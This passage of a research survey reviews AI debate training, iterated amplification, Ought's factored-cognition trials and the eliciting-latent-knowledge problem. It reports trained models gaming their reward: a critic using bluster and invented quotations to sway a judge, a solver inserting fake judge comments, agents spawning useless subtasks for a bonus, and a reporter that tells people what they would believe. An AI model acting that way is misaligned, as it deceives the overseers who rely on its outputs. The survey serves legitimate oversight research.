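| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The first is less robust than it looks, because it fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

In the successful pairings, the critic could sort correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, but in the last two it could not. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough, since this was true of the models in all five pairings.

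The judges also behaved differently. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts from sessions without a critic, compared with 16–31% from sessions with one. When there was a critic, the judge tended to summarise its objection instead of checking it. Both weaknesses occurred in the same two pairings, and the three successful pairings used the most capable models, so it is impossible to tell from five pairings which factor matters most.

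When debate helped, it was mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In training, this error is more harmful than rejecting a correct solution because it rewards the model for bad reasoning. A single critique was enough in the successful pairings, where adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

The form of debate that Elasky and colleagues tested is milder than the 2018 game, because the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. In the comments on their forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they accepted a reader's objection that it is not adversarial. They also did not train any model on the verdicts, so their results show when critiques from a critic that was not trained to win are informative.

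Training could change the critiques, because a critic learns what misleads the judge. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated this training by selection. For each of 28 questions in programming, puzzles and formal proof, the researchers generated 50 solutions and had a critic write 50 critiques of every solution. A judge scored the combinations. Selecting the solutions that scored best, and the critiques that lowered their scores most, approximates a contest between two trained opponents. With a round of rebuttals, one question took 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

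On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered the share that were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

If the same were true of training, a developer could use a fixed critic and drop the contest between opponents, which is the core of debate. But selection handles each question separately and can only choose among what the model already writes, whereas training can discover a trick that works on every question. The researchers at Arcadia Alignment named this as a limitation of their method.

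### Two training experiments on mathematics

In 2026, two groups reported training a solver and a critic against each other. Wells and colleagues ran the smaller project, which Kenton and colleagues discuss in their 2026 paper on debate training. One Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters played both roles, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge. The critic earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. After training, the model solved more held-out problems than one trained without a critic, but fewer than one trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Wells and colleagues ran each method only once, so the ranking is tentative.

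Meanwhile, the judging deteriorated. In the four-turn version, the judge began to reject many correct solutions after about fifty training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It sometimes called the solution correct in its first turn and then attacked it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The solutions kept improving because the training algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average. If the critic's bluster led the judge to accept only 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones, the correct solutions would still score better on average, so training would favour them. The signal would be weak, and it would disappear if the two rates became equal.

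Kenton and colleagues published the larger experiment, run at Google DeepMind, in August 2026. One player, Alice, solves a problem like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The other, Bob, criticises her solution. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles, while the judge stays fixed. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

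At its peak, the model trained with Bob solved 74.7% of held-out problems, compared with peaks of 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with RLVR. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a fallible judge instead of an answer checker.

The two-point gain is small and matters less than what happened after the peak. Accuracy fell as training continued without Bob, but stayed close to its best level with him. On a task without known answers, a developer cannot see where the peak is and so cannot stop training there. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the truth for much longer when Bob took part.

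Without Bob, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into her answers. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of her answers contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these habits with Bob, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

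The team also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, since prompted behavior is easier to train away than behavior learned in training.

Bob did not become an honest critic. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned reward only when the judge voted against Alice, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, which seldom won him a majority.

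He behaved worse when the team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and easily swaying the judge. Letting Alice reply restored accuracy to nearly the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Rebuttals helped a weak judge during training, although they had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests without training.

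### Word limits and the disagreement about reward hacking

A word limit helped restrain Bob. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The team then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Even with the 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless some rule restrains them.

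The 150-word limit also restricts honest criticism, since a subtle error may take longer to explain. OpenAI's human debaters had the same problem in 2019, when the honest side had 250 characters to expose the ambiguity about the iceberg.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that reward hacking got worse for Wells and colleagues because the problems were too easy for the model. Qwen3 could already solve most of them, although Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it something to learn. It could also already judge solutions well. A critic that starts out this capable has little real skill left to gain, and once most solutions are correct, it can win more often only by getting correct ones rejected. By contrast, the Google DeepMind model initially solved slightly under two thirds of its problems, so Bob had many real errors to find.

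The word limit probably matters at least as much. The critic in Wells and colleagues' project could write up to 768 tokens (several hundred words), and Google DeepMind's runs without a limit ended in a similar takeover. The judges also differed, since Google DeepMind's standard judge reasoned step by step before voting. Speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, because Bob also did so in Google DeepMind's main runs. No run combined Google DeepMind's rules with the easier problems, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

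The two projects agree that solutions can improve even when the critic argues unfairly, but not on whether the judge stays reliable. A judge that gets steadily worse over a long run may eventually stop favouring correct solutions.

Results also differ on whether a fixed critic is good enough. Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic, but Google DeepMind's preliminary runs with a fixed critic went no better than those without a critic, and sometimes worse. One possible reason is that Alice learns what a fixed critic overlooks over a long training run, an effect that selecting among fifty samples would not reveal.

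Neither training project used the protocols that theorists had designed to counter obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with one of these protocols, prover-estimator debate, in *When Debate Fails*. The training failed, but the models had only one billion parameters, so the failure is weak evidence about capable models.

### People and models as judges

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob according to the correct answers. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict, so the judge was part of what held debate back. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and model judges respond to debate.

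The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each, one assigned to defend a true statement and the other a false one. The judges knew less about the topics than the debaters did, but no text was hidden from them. They chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

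Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be regression to the mean. Pooling several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4b dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models started far above the human participants and had less room to improve, but that does not explain why some judges got worse.

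*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) supports the result for human judges. It studied claims about COVID-19 with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views, and both groups judged more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Mainstream judges who started and ended with a wrong answer also became more confident in it after consultancy.

The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggest why one-sided advice works badly. When people were unsure of an answer, models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. People resisted falsehoods better when they were already confident of the truth, but judges who need help are usually unsure.

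In all these studies with human judges, the debaters were people or models that had not been trained to persuade human judges. People may be better judges than small models but may still have weaknesses that a trained debater would find.

### What remains untested

The 2026 training runs used mathematics because researchers could compare every verdict with a known answer. A developer can use RLVR for such problems, and it did better than debate in Google DeepMind's runs. Debate is meant for work that no program can check. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether its benefits carry over to such work, where they expect judges to have more trouble telling a plausible argument from a sound one.

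None of these training runs used people to judge the debates while the debaters were learning. Arnesen and colleagues came closest, with a judge tuned on people's earlier verdicts. In 2023, Radhakrishnan had listed experiments with human judges among the next steps. The obstacle is partly the number of verdicts needed. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates per training step, so 100 steps would require 51,200 verdicts. At five minutes per verdict, one run would take people more than 4,000 hours to judge.

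Under the 2018 plan, a model trained on people's verdicts would judge most debates, which would reduce the number people had to judge themselves. But debaters keep changing during training, and a model trained on verdicts about old arguments may misjudge new ones. People would therefore have to keep supplying verdicts, and none of these experiments shows how many would be enough.

There is also no public record of debate being used to make a commercial model. Two months after the Google DeepMind results, Bodkin and colleagues stated that no such use was documented. The Google DeepMind paper describes a research experiment and reports no use in a released model. It also lists drawbacks that a developer would notice. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice, so the model took longer to reach its peak. Debate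 also made the software more complex and the training harder to manage. On the experiment's mathematics problems, a developer with an answer checker would have accepted these drawbacks and ended up with a less accurate model.

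## Iterated amplification: toy algorithms, human trials and summaries of books

Iterated amplification gives a person several copies of one model as assistants, whereas debate helps a judge by setting two models against each other. The person breaks a question into parts that the model can already handle. Christiano and colleagues designed the method for questions too large for one person to answer well, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. A developer could instead train a model to imitate people's judgements of the designs, but those judgements may be poor. Waiting to see how the finished systems perform would take about ten years per example.

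### The training loop

Call the person H and the model X. One pass of the loop works as follows.

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help, for instance how the building costs of the two designs compare.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks further subquestions.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps. Researchers call this distillation.
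5. The loop starts again with the improved X.

Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team of H and the copies of X. At the start X answers at random, so the team does no better than H alone, and X learns only the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then rely on X for those and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

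Comparing transit designs also requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. The loop is built around a person, H, so that X can learn these judgements from how H splits questions and weighs the answers. Nobody then has to write down a formula for a good transit system.

One person, H, could not answer enough questions to train a large model, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. H works through a limited number of questions with X, and H′ learns from the records which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers. H′ and X then produce most of the training data together. H′ has less to learn than X because it only splits questions and combines answers, but it must keep learning as X's answers change.

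### Two rounds with a permutation

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles. The simplest concerns a permutation, which you can picture as a row of 64 lockers. Each locker contains a slip with a locker number, and every number appears on exactly one slip. Starting at locker x, you go to the locker named on the slip, read the slip there, and continue for k steps. If σ(x) is the number on the slip in locker x, you end up at locker σ^k(x), and the puzzle is to find that locker.

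A hand-coded program played the part of H. It used two rules:

- σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))
- σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

An even number of steps can be taken as one half followed by the other, and an odd number needs one more step at the end. The program could read any single slip, and it queried X about anything longer.

In a row of only eight lockers, for example, the slips might lead from 1 to 4, then to 2, 7, 5, 3, 8, 6 and back to 1. In the first round X is untrained, but the program can complete walks of two or three steps by reading slips. For two steps from locker 1, it reads 4 and then 2, so the answer is 2. X trains on many such answers until, given a whole row of lockers, it can output the end of a short walk at once.

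In the second round, the program receives a question about seven steps from locker 1. Seven is twice three plus one, so the program queries X for three steps from locker 1 and gets 7, then queries X for three steps from locker 7 and gets 8. For the last step, it reads the slip in locker 8, which gives 6. X is then trained to output 6 directly. After this round, X can handle walks of four to seven steps. The next three rounds cover up to 15, 31 and 63 steps.

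In the experiment these stages overlapped, and the puzzles grew from 8 to 64 elements as X improved. The only answers to long walks that X saw were the ones the team worked out. But errors on short walks cause errors on longer ones. If X is right about three-step walks 99% of the time, a seven-step answer that depends on two of them is right only about 98% of the time, and the answers to longer walks depend on that one.

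### The ideal limit

If the loop continued until X reproduced the team's answers perfectly, X would answer as H would with help from copies of X, each of which would also answer as H would with such help, and so on without end. Christiano calls this limit HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "humans consulting HCH". In the notation above, HCH = Amplify^H(HCH).

HCH resembles an organisation staffed by copies of one person. The copy at the top receives the question and sends subquestions to copies below, who do the same. If each copy asks five subquestions, the tenth level below the top has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, copies. Each copy works briefly on its own small question.

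Amplification can succeed only if such an organisation can answer hard questions well and training can reproduce its answers. The 2018 experiments tested only the training, because the program was known to split the puzzles correctly.

X learned to solve all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. The program had to demonstrate between 6,000 and 24,000 decomposition steps per puzzle, whereas the model trained directly needed tens of millions of correct answers. A person could conceivably supply thousands of demonstrations but not millions of answers. However, Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because the team had to call X and H′ several times to produce each training answer.

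The researchers acknowledged their simplifications. A program replaced the human, so the experiments did not test whether people can break interesting real problems into parts. The correct answers were computable, which made progress easy to measure but meant that nobody needed amplification for these puzzles. X learned by imitation, although the researchers expected many important applications to use the team's judgements as a reward. The training questions also included every subquestion that would come up. For a real task, the designer would have to ensure this without knowing in advance what people will ask.

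### People who each saw a fragment

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied the question the puzzles had left open. It used the term "factored cognition" for solving a hard problem by splitting it among many people who each see only a small piece. Christiano donated to Ought, and people from OpenAI took part in its early sessions. Ought considered the AI systems of the time too weak for open-ended reasoning, so it used people in every role.

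Ought (2018) described its first trials as exploratory. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one small workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and either answered its question or passed subquestions on to others. A question that took one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

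In a looser format, participants took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming puzzles, each leaving notes for the next person. 98 people signed up, took 281 turns and solved 4 of 40 puzzles. Some parts of the puzzles were easy to separate from the rest. *Solving math problems by relay*, a discussion of this trial, mentions a puzzle that needed a fast test for prime numbers, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. In other cases, participants inherited bugs from strangers. The low success rate is hard to interpret because some participants could not have solved these puzzles alone either, and 15 of the 40 puzzles received fewer than five turns.

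In 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers piece by piece and had them check answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subquestions. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. And if a person or an AI system can already produce good answers as a whole, there is no point in reproducing that ability by splitting the task into pieces.

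In the new trials, two experts read a music review and gave competing answers to a question about it. One was honest and the other tried to deceive. The judge could read only part of the review, at most 650 characters, and could ask up to six further questions. Both experts answered each of these, and a different judge, with the same limits, had to decide which answer was honest.

The trees were still too large. One took more than two months and 195 assignments by 22 people, without reaching a verdict. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but many of their strategies suited only the rules of the game and the music reviews. Avoidable mistakes also let the dishonest expert win, so Ought planned to give each step to several people. To make the trees manageable, it let the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest to each other, which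 made the procedure much more like debate. After these changes, Ought still had not shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design with short, fixed arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, made a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step and decided, for instance, whether certain quotations supported a subclaim. A claim was accepted only if the judges accepted every step. Ought analysed 49 arguments, with 2,722 judgements in total.

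At its best, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the best cut-offs after seeing the data. With two other reported settings, accuracy was 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The results were so sensitive to the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

The fragments were part of the problem. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could have seen that they were adults, but the clues were scattered through it, and the opposing expert could not find a 200-character quotation that made this clear.

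### From trials to a research assistant

Ought also tried to automate the splitting with GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. One system split factual questions into parts, searched Google for each part and combined the results. It answered about 30% of a test set correctly. On estimation questions, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, the model's steps matched people's steps 15% of the time.

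After the film-review trial, Ought wanted to build deeper arguments and eventually evaluate claims about whole collections of books. The later posts listed on its website instead introduce forecasting as a focus and then Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers, answers questions about them and summarises them. Ought kept part of the original idea. It argued for supervising the steps an AI system takes to reach an answer instead of the result, and it released ICE, a software library for programs that combine many model calls. But a literature tool can be useful without a loop that trains a model on combined answers.

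The trials fit the explanation that the methods were immature. Ought built several applications for the trials and was planning another when the trees became unmanageable, so neither missing software nor a lack of interest in working systems explains this history. Human stand-ins do make the method look slower than it would be with AI. A model can answer a subquestion in seconds, so the tree that ran for two months might have taken minutes. But greater speed would not have helped the expert who needed more than 200 characters to explain who the activists were.

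### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI came closest to running amplification at full scale when it trained GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, to summarise novels. A rater would normally have to read a novel before judging a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until a single text covered the whole book. The team trained the model on summaries written by people and on people's comparisons of its attempts. Raters working on the later stages could use the model's earlier summaries to judge quickly without having read the book.

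The finished model wrote sensible summaries, which were as good as human-written ones for about 5% of the books. Another model, given only these summaries, did well on a standard test of questions about books and film scripts.

Christiano, an inventor of amplification, was one of the researchers who applied part of it to a capable model. The project also meets a central requirement of the scheme, because the model learned from human judgements that its own earlier work had made possible. By the levels in the first section, the project counts as training a capable model, at least for this part of amplification.

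In amplification, a person also decides how to split each question, but here the same rule applied to every book. That rule makes supervision simple but is less flexible. If a character borrows a key in chapter 2 and the key matters only in chapter 30, the summary of chapter 2 will probably leave it out. A person using amplification could go back and ask who had the key, but a rater who sees only the summaries would not know to ask.

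The project also left out distillation of the whole task. The finished model still had to work through a book section by section, whereas a model trained by amplification would learn to summarise the book directly. Amplification needs this step to continue beyond the first task, because the distilled model could then assist with a harder one, such as comparing all of an author's novels.

Language models can now process most novels whole, so developers no longer need to split a book into sections for a model to summarize it. Raters still have the original problem of judging a summary of a book they haven't read.

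### Limits that Christiano saw

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and listed several ways it might be. The first was that some parts of human thinking might be too large to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split safely. He also worried that amplification might magnify certain errors along with ability.

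The largest prize, $5,000, went to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, in small pieces. Another winner, Eric Langlois, addressed the hope that people who see only small pieces of text are harder to manipulate. Langlois argued that a harmful input could still steer the whole system, even if no single piece could corrupt its reader. William Saunders, who later worked at Ought, added that small pieces may make such an input harder to notice, because nobody sees enough of it to recognise the attack.

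In 2021, Christiano still thought iterated amplification was a plausible way to train AI systems that surpass people, but he considered every version unsatisfactory in some respect and named two limits.

The first concerns knowledge that the tree of questions cannot reach. A model that has read millions of translated sentences may be able to detect that a phrase sounds wrong without any reasoning that a person could break into steps. Training on the tree's answers would not draw out this knowledge, so a developer would have to choose between a less capable model trained by amplification and a more capable one trained in some other way.

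The second limit is the obfuscated argument problem from debate. In amplification, a wrong subanswer can stay hidden in a large tree even when nobody is dishonest. Christiano still thought the tree could be far larger than anything a person could check, but now believed the models' abilities limited its size.

These limits led Christiano to imitative generalisation, a related training method, and then to a search for the hardest cases that such methods could not handle. Researchers found the second limit, a theoretical flaw that amplification shared with debate, through OpenAI's trials of debate. Amplification therefore lost some of its appeal without a failed attempt to train a large model with it.

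### Can people split any problem?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has criticised the assumption behind all of this work, that people can divide hard problems into small ones. He accepts that some problems divide well, as assembly lines and markets with many interchangeable products show. But he argues that an alignment method built on decomposition has to divide nearly every problem, including the subproblems, and that a single part that doesn't divide well can ruin the result.

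In 2018 Christiano and colleagues pointed out that organisations often outperform individuals. Wentworth replied that this is weak evidence, because a group of 100 people can match any individual by letting one member do all the work. Amplification needs the group to succeed when every member does only a small task, and successful organisations rarely work like that.

Wentworth also expects HCH to inherit the problems of human organisations, since it consists of imitated people. Even if everyone means well, somebody deep in the tree might ignore the assigned question and send up an urgent, persuasive message that is wrong, and whoever receives it may pass it on. In a tree with millions of members there will be many such messages, and the most persuasive will travel furthest, whether or not they are true.

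Wei Dai replied that human organisations suffer largely because their members want different things. Employees may exaggerate their contributions, and managers may protect their departments. Copies of one person share the same goals, and HCH has as much free labour as it needs. If economists' explanations of inefficiency are right, most of the inefficiency should disappear under these conditions. Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons but thought Wentworth had not shown why ordinary office problems would occur in it.

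Wentworth answered that members of small start-ups and non-profits often share goals but still struggle to coordinate. He said much of the difficulty is working out which work was valuable and which caused a failure. Ben Pace, another participant in the discussion, gave the example of a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk. They saved much of that time once everyone paid a fixed price for the risk they took, because the price conveyed information that had been hard to work out in discussion.

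The exchange is about how much of the trouble in organisations comes from conflicting interests and how much from missing information. Identical copies would remove the conflict but not the lack of information. In Ought's trials, the judges of the film reviews were not competing with one another, but they still made mistakes when the step they were shown left out relevant context. The trials were short and allowed little practice, so the results do not show that better methods of splitting up the work would fail too.

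### Agents trained to delegate

Delegation between copies of a model became common in 2025 and 2026, for reasons other than those behind iterated amplification. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex can start subagents, which are instances of a model that each do part of a job. Several groups also trained models to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play every role. An agent can hand a subtask to a new copy of itself, which can start further copies, and training improves the model's behaviour at every level at once.

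Each copy earns reward for its own task and, optionally, a bonus for delegating well:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its direct subtasks that succeeded)

With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task and sees two of its three subtasks succeed earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. The bonus uses the share of subtasks that succeed because the model exploited a bonus based on the number. Ten trivial subtasks would have added 4 points, so the model learned to start many copies on easy, unnecessary work, and its performance on the actual task collapsed.

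Delegation helped considerably. In a crafting game where making one object requires making others first, a model limited to about 8,000 tokens of context succeeded on 24% of tasks alone and 95% with delegation. With a much larger context, the success rates were 73% alone and 96% with delegation, and on the hardest tasks they were 20% and 88%. On research questions that required web searches, delegation raised the success rate from 24% to 40%, but it took about 18 times as long on questions that both versions answered.

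As in amplification, these agents solve a hard task with the help of their own copies. The results show that a model can learn to split at least some tasks usefully, several levels deep. Gandhi and colleagues note that most subtasks in their experiments resembled smaller versions of the whole task. Many real jobs, however, need different kinds of subtasks, such as searching, writing and testing.

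Christiano and colleagues wanted amplification to provide a training signal for tasks whose results nobody can check. Gandhi and colleagues' main tasks did not need this, because they had known answers or a program to verify success. An AI judge scored the subtasks that no program could check. No person decided how to split the work or weigh the results, so the tree of agents included no human judgement about what a good answer is. The trained model also keeps delegating when people use it, whereas amplification uses the tree only to teach a model that can then answer directly.

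Developers therefore adopted the part of the idea that lets models do longer and harder jobs. This supports the explanation that they had no pressing need for the rest, since they could already reward delegation with ordinary checks. It also makes it less likely that coordinating many model calls was too hard to program.

### When splitting hides deception

For amplification to make AI safer, decomposition would have to help people notice when an AI system is doing something wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this in which GPT-5-mini split the tasks, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and the model combined everything into a final answer. This reverses the roles in amplification, and nobody trained a model on the results, but it directly tested whether splitting a task into small questions preserves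 what an overseer needs to know.

The test used 191 questions on which the model had little confidence. Splitting improved accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and did not help on any of the three sets of deception problems, where the task was to spot lying or sabotage.

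The model's choice of subtasks explains this result. Given a conversation in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so no human received that question. There were only about thirty deception problems, and the participants were not experts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The mechanism is easier to trust because it is visible in the subtasks. Saunders raised a similar worry in 2018, that people who see only small pieces may miss an attack on the whole.

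*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) cited this failure and revised the procedure so that the model first stated the overall aim and explained how each subtask served it. Across 3,957 questions, groups of three people were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly by itself, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it answered wrongly. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two conditions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

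People had become more likely to agree with the model, including when it was wrong. The interface probably encouraged this by filling in answers to subtasks on which the model was confident. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, and participants mostly reviewed the model's work.

In an amplification loop, the person's combined answer becomes the model's next training target. If assistance makes people repeat the model's errors, the loop would train the model on those errors after a person had approved them. A developer could reduce this risk by showing people evidence but not the model's answers, but the copies of the model would then save less labour than intended.

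## Eliciting latent knowledge: a problem posed without an algorithm

One of Christiano's doubts about amplification was that a model can know things that no tree of small questions would reveal. In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, he and his colleagues treated this as a separate problem and posed it in a deliberately simple setting.

### The vault

The setting is a building that guards a diamond. Its owner does not know how to operate its cameras and many other devices, so an AI system runs them. The system relies on a predictor, which takes the current camera footage and a possible plan and outputs the footage that the cameras will record if the system carries out the plan. The system searches through many plans and chooses one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

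Some plans make the diamond look safe on camera without protecting it. A thief might swap it for a fake, or someone might put a picture of it in front of the camera. People who see only the footage would approve such a plan. Extra cameras would make the deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because a more capable system might fool those too. The owner would then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

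If the predictor correctly forecasts what the cameras will show after the swap, its calculations presumably represent the swap itself. The proposal is therefore to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" With a truthful reporter, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how the theft worked.

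### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens. They label the footage, and training rewards the reporter for matching their labels. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI does things people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible but described two very different reporters the training could produce.

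The direct translator finds what the predictor has computed and expresses it in human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted footage to compute what a person who saw them would believe. The table compares their answers about whether the diamond is still in the vault.

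| What happens | What the cameras show | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera with a photograph | A hand, then a photograph | Yes | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames | What looks like the diamond | No | No | Yes |

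The two reporters give the same answers in the first three cases, so they get the same score, and more such examples would not separate them. They differ only in the last case, which people cannot label correctly. If that case ended up in the training data, the labeller would write "yes", and training would penalise the direct translator for being right. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, since the problem remains even if every label is correct. They did not know which reporter training would produce.

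### Propose and refute

Christiano and colleagues approached the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which that strategy could produce a bad reporter. The builder may reply that this world is contradictory or that the strategy would work there. If neither reply holds, the builder needs a new strategy.

A case can count as a counterexample even if it is very unlikely, but it must involve a clear failure, in which the question is straightforward, the answer is plainly wrong and the model has the latent knowledge to answer correctly. Training with the builder's new strategy must take only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, because developers might otherwise prefer a less safe system that takes less computation.

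In most of the cases, both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. Real models are messier, but a strategy that works for them should also work in this simpler case, so failing here is enough to reject it.

### Better labels

The builder's first improvement is to have a person tamper with the vault and then label the footage. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could discover. The person at the controls thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. The person who exploited number 9 labels the footage as tampered with, so a reporter that imitates the observer is penalized.

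The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the labels as well as the direct translator does, but it still misses an attack that depends on something no person knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

So the builder gives people AI assistants to help them learn the missing science. Debate or amplification might train these assistants, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they work perfectly. The breaker replies that ordinary training may acquire some knowledge with less compute than any process that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could take far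 more compute to train. When the compute for assistants runs out, the predictor may still have knowledge that the assisted people lack. A reporter that simulates those people would fit every label and miss any tampering that relies on that knowledge.

Christiano had come to think the worst problems with debate and amplification were those that would remain even if both worked as intended. Imitative generalisation, which was meant to close the gap between human science and machine learning, also ran into a counterexample.

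By this stage the "human simulator" no longer resembles an ordinary person watching a screen. The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) points out that the simulator is only one of many bad reporters that could answer every training question correctly.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a contest it opened in January 2022, that better data alone would probably not be enough. It suspected that training would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved a related theorem, that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers that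 its evaluators would mark as true. In one of their examples, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody has measured sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about sunshine against the truth.

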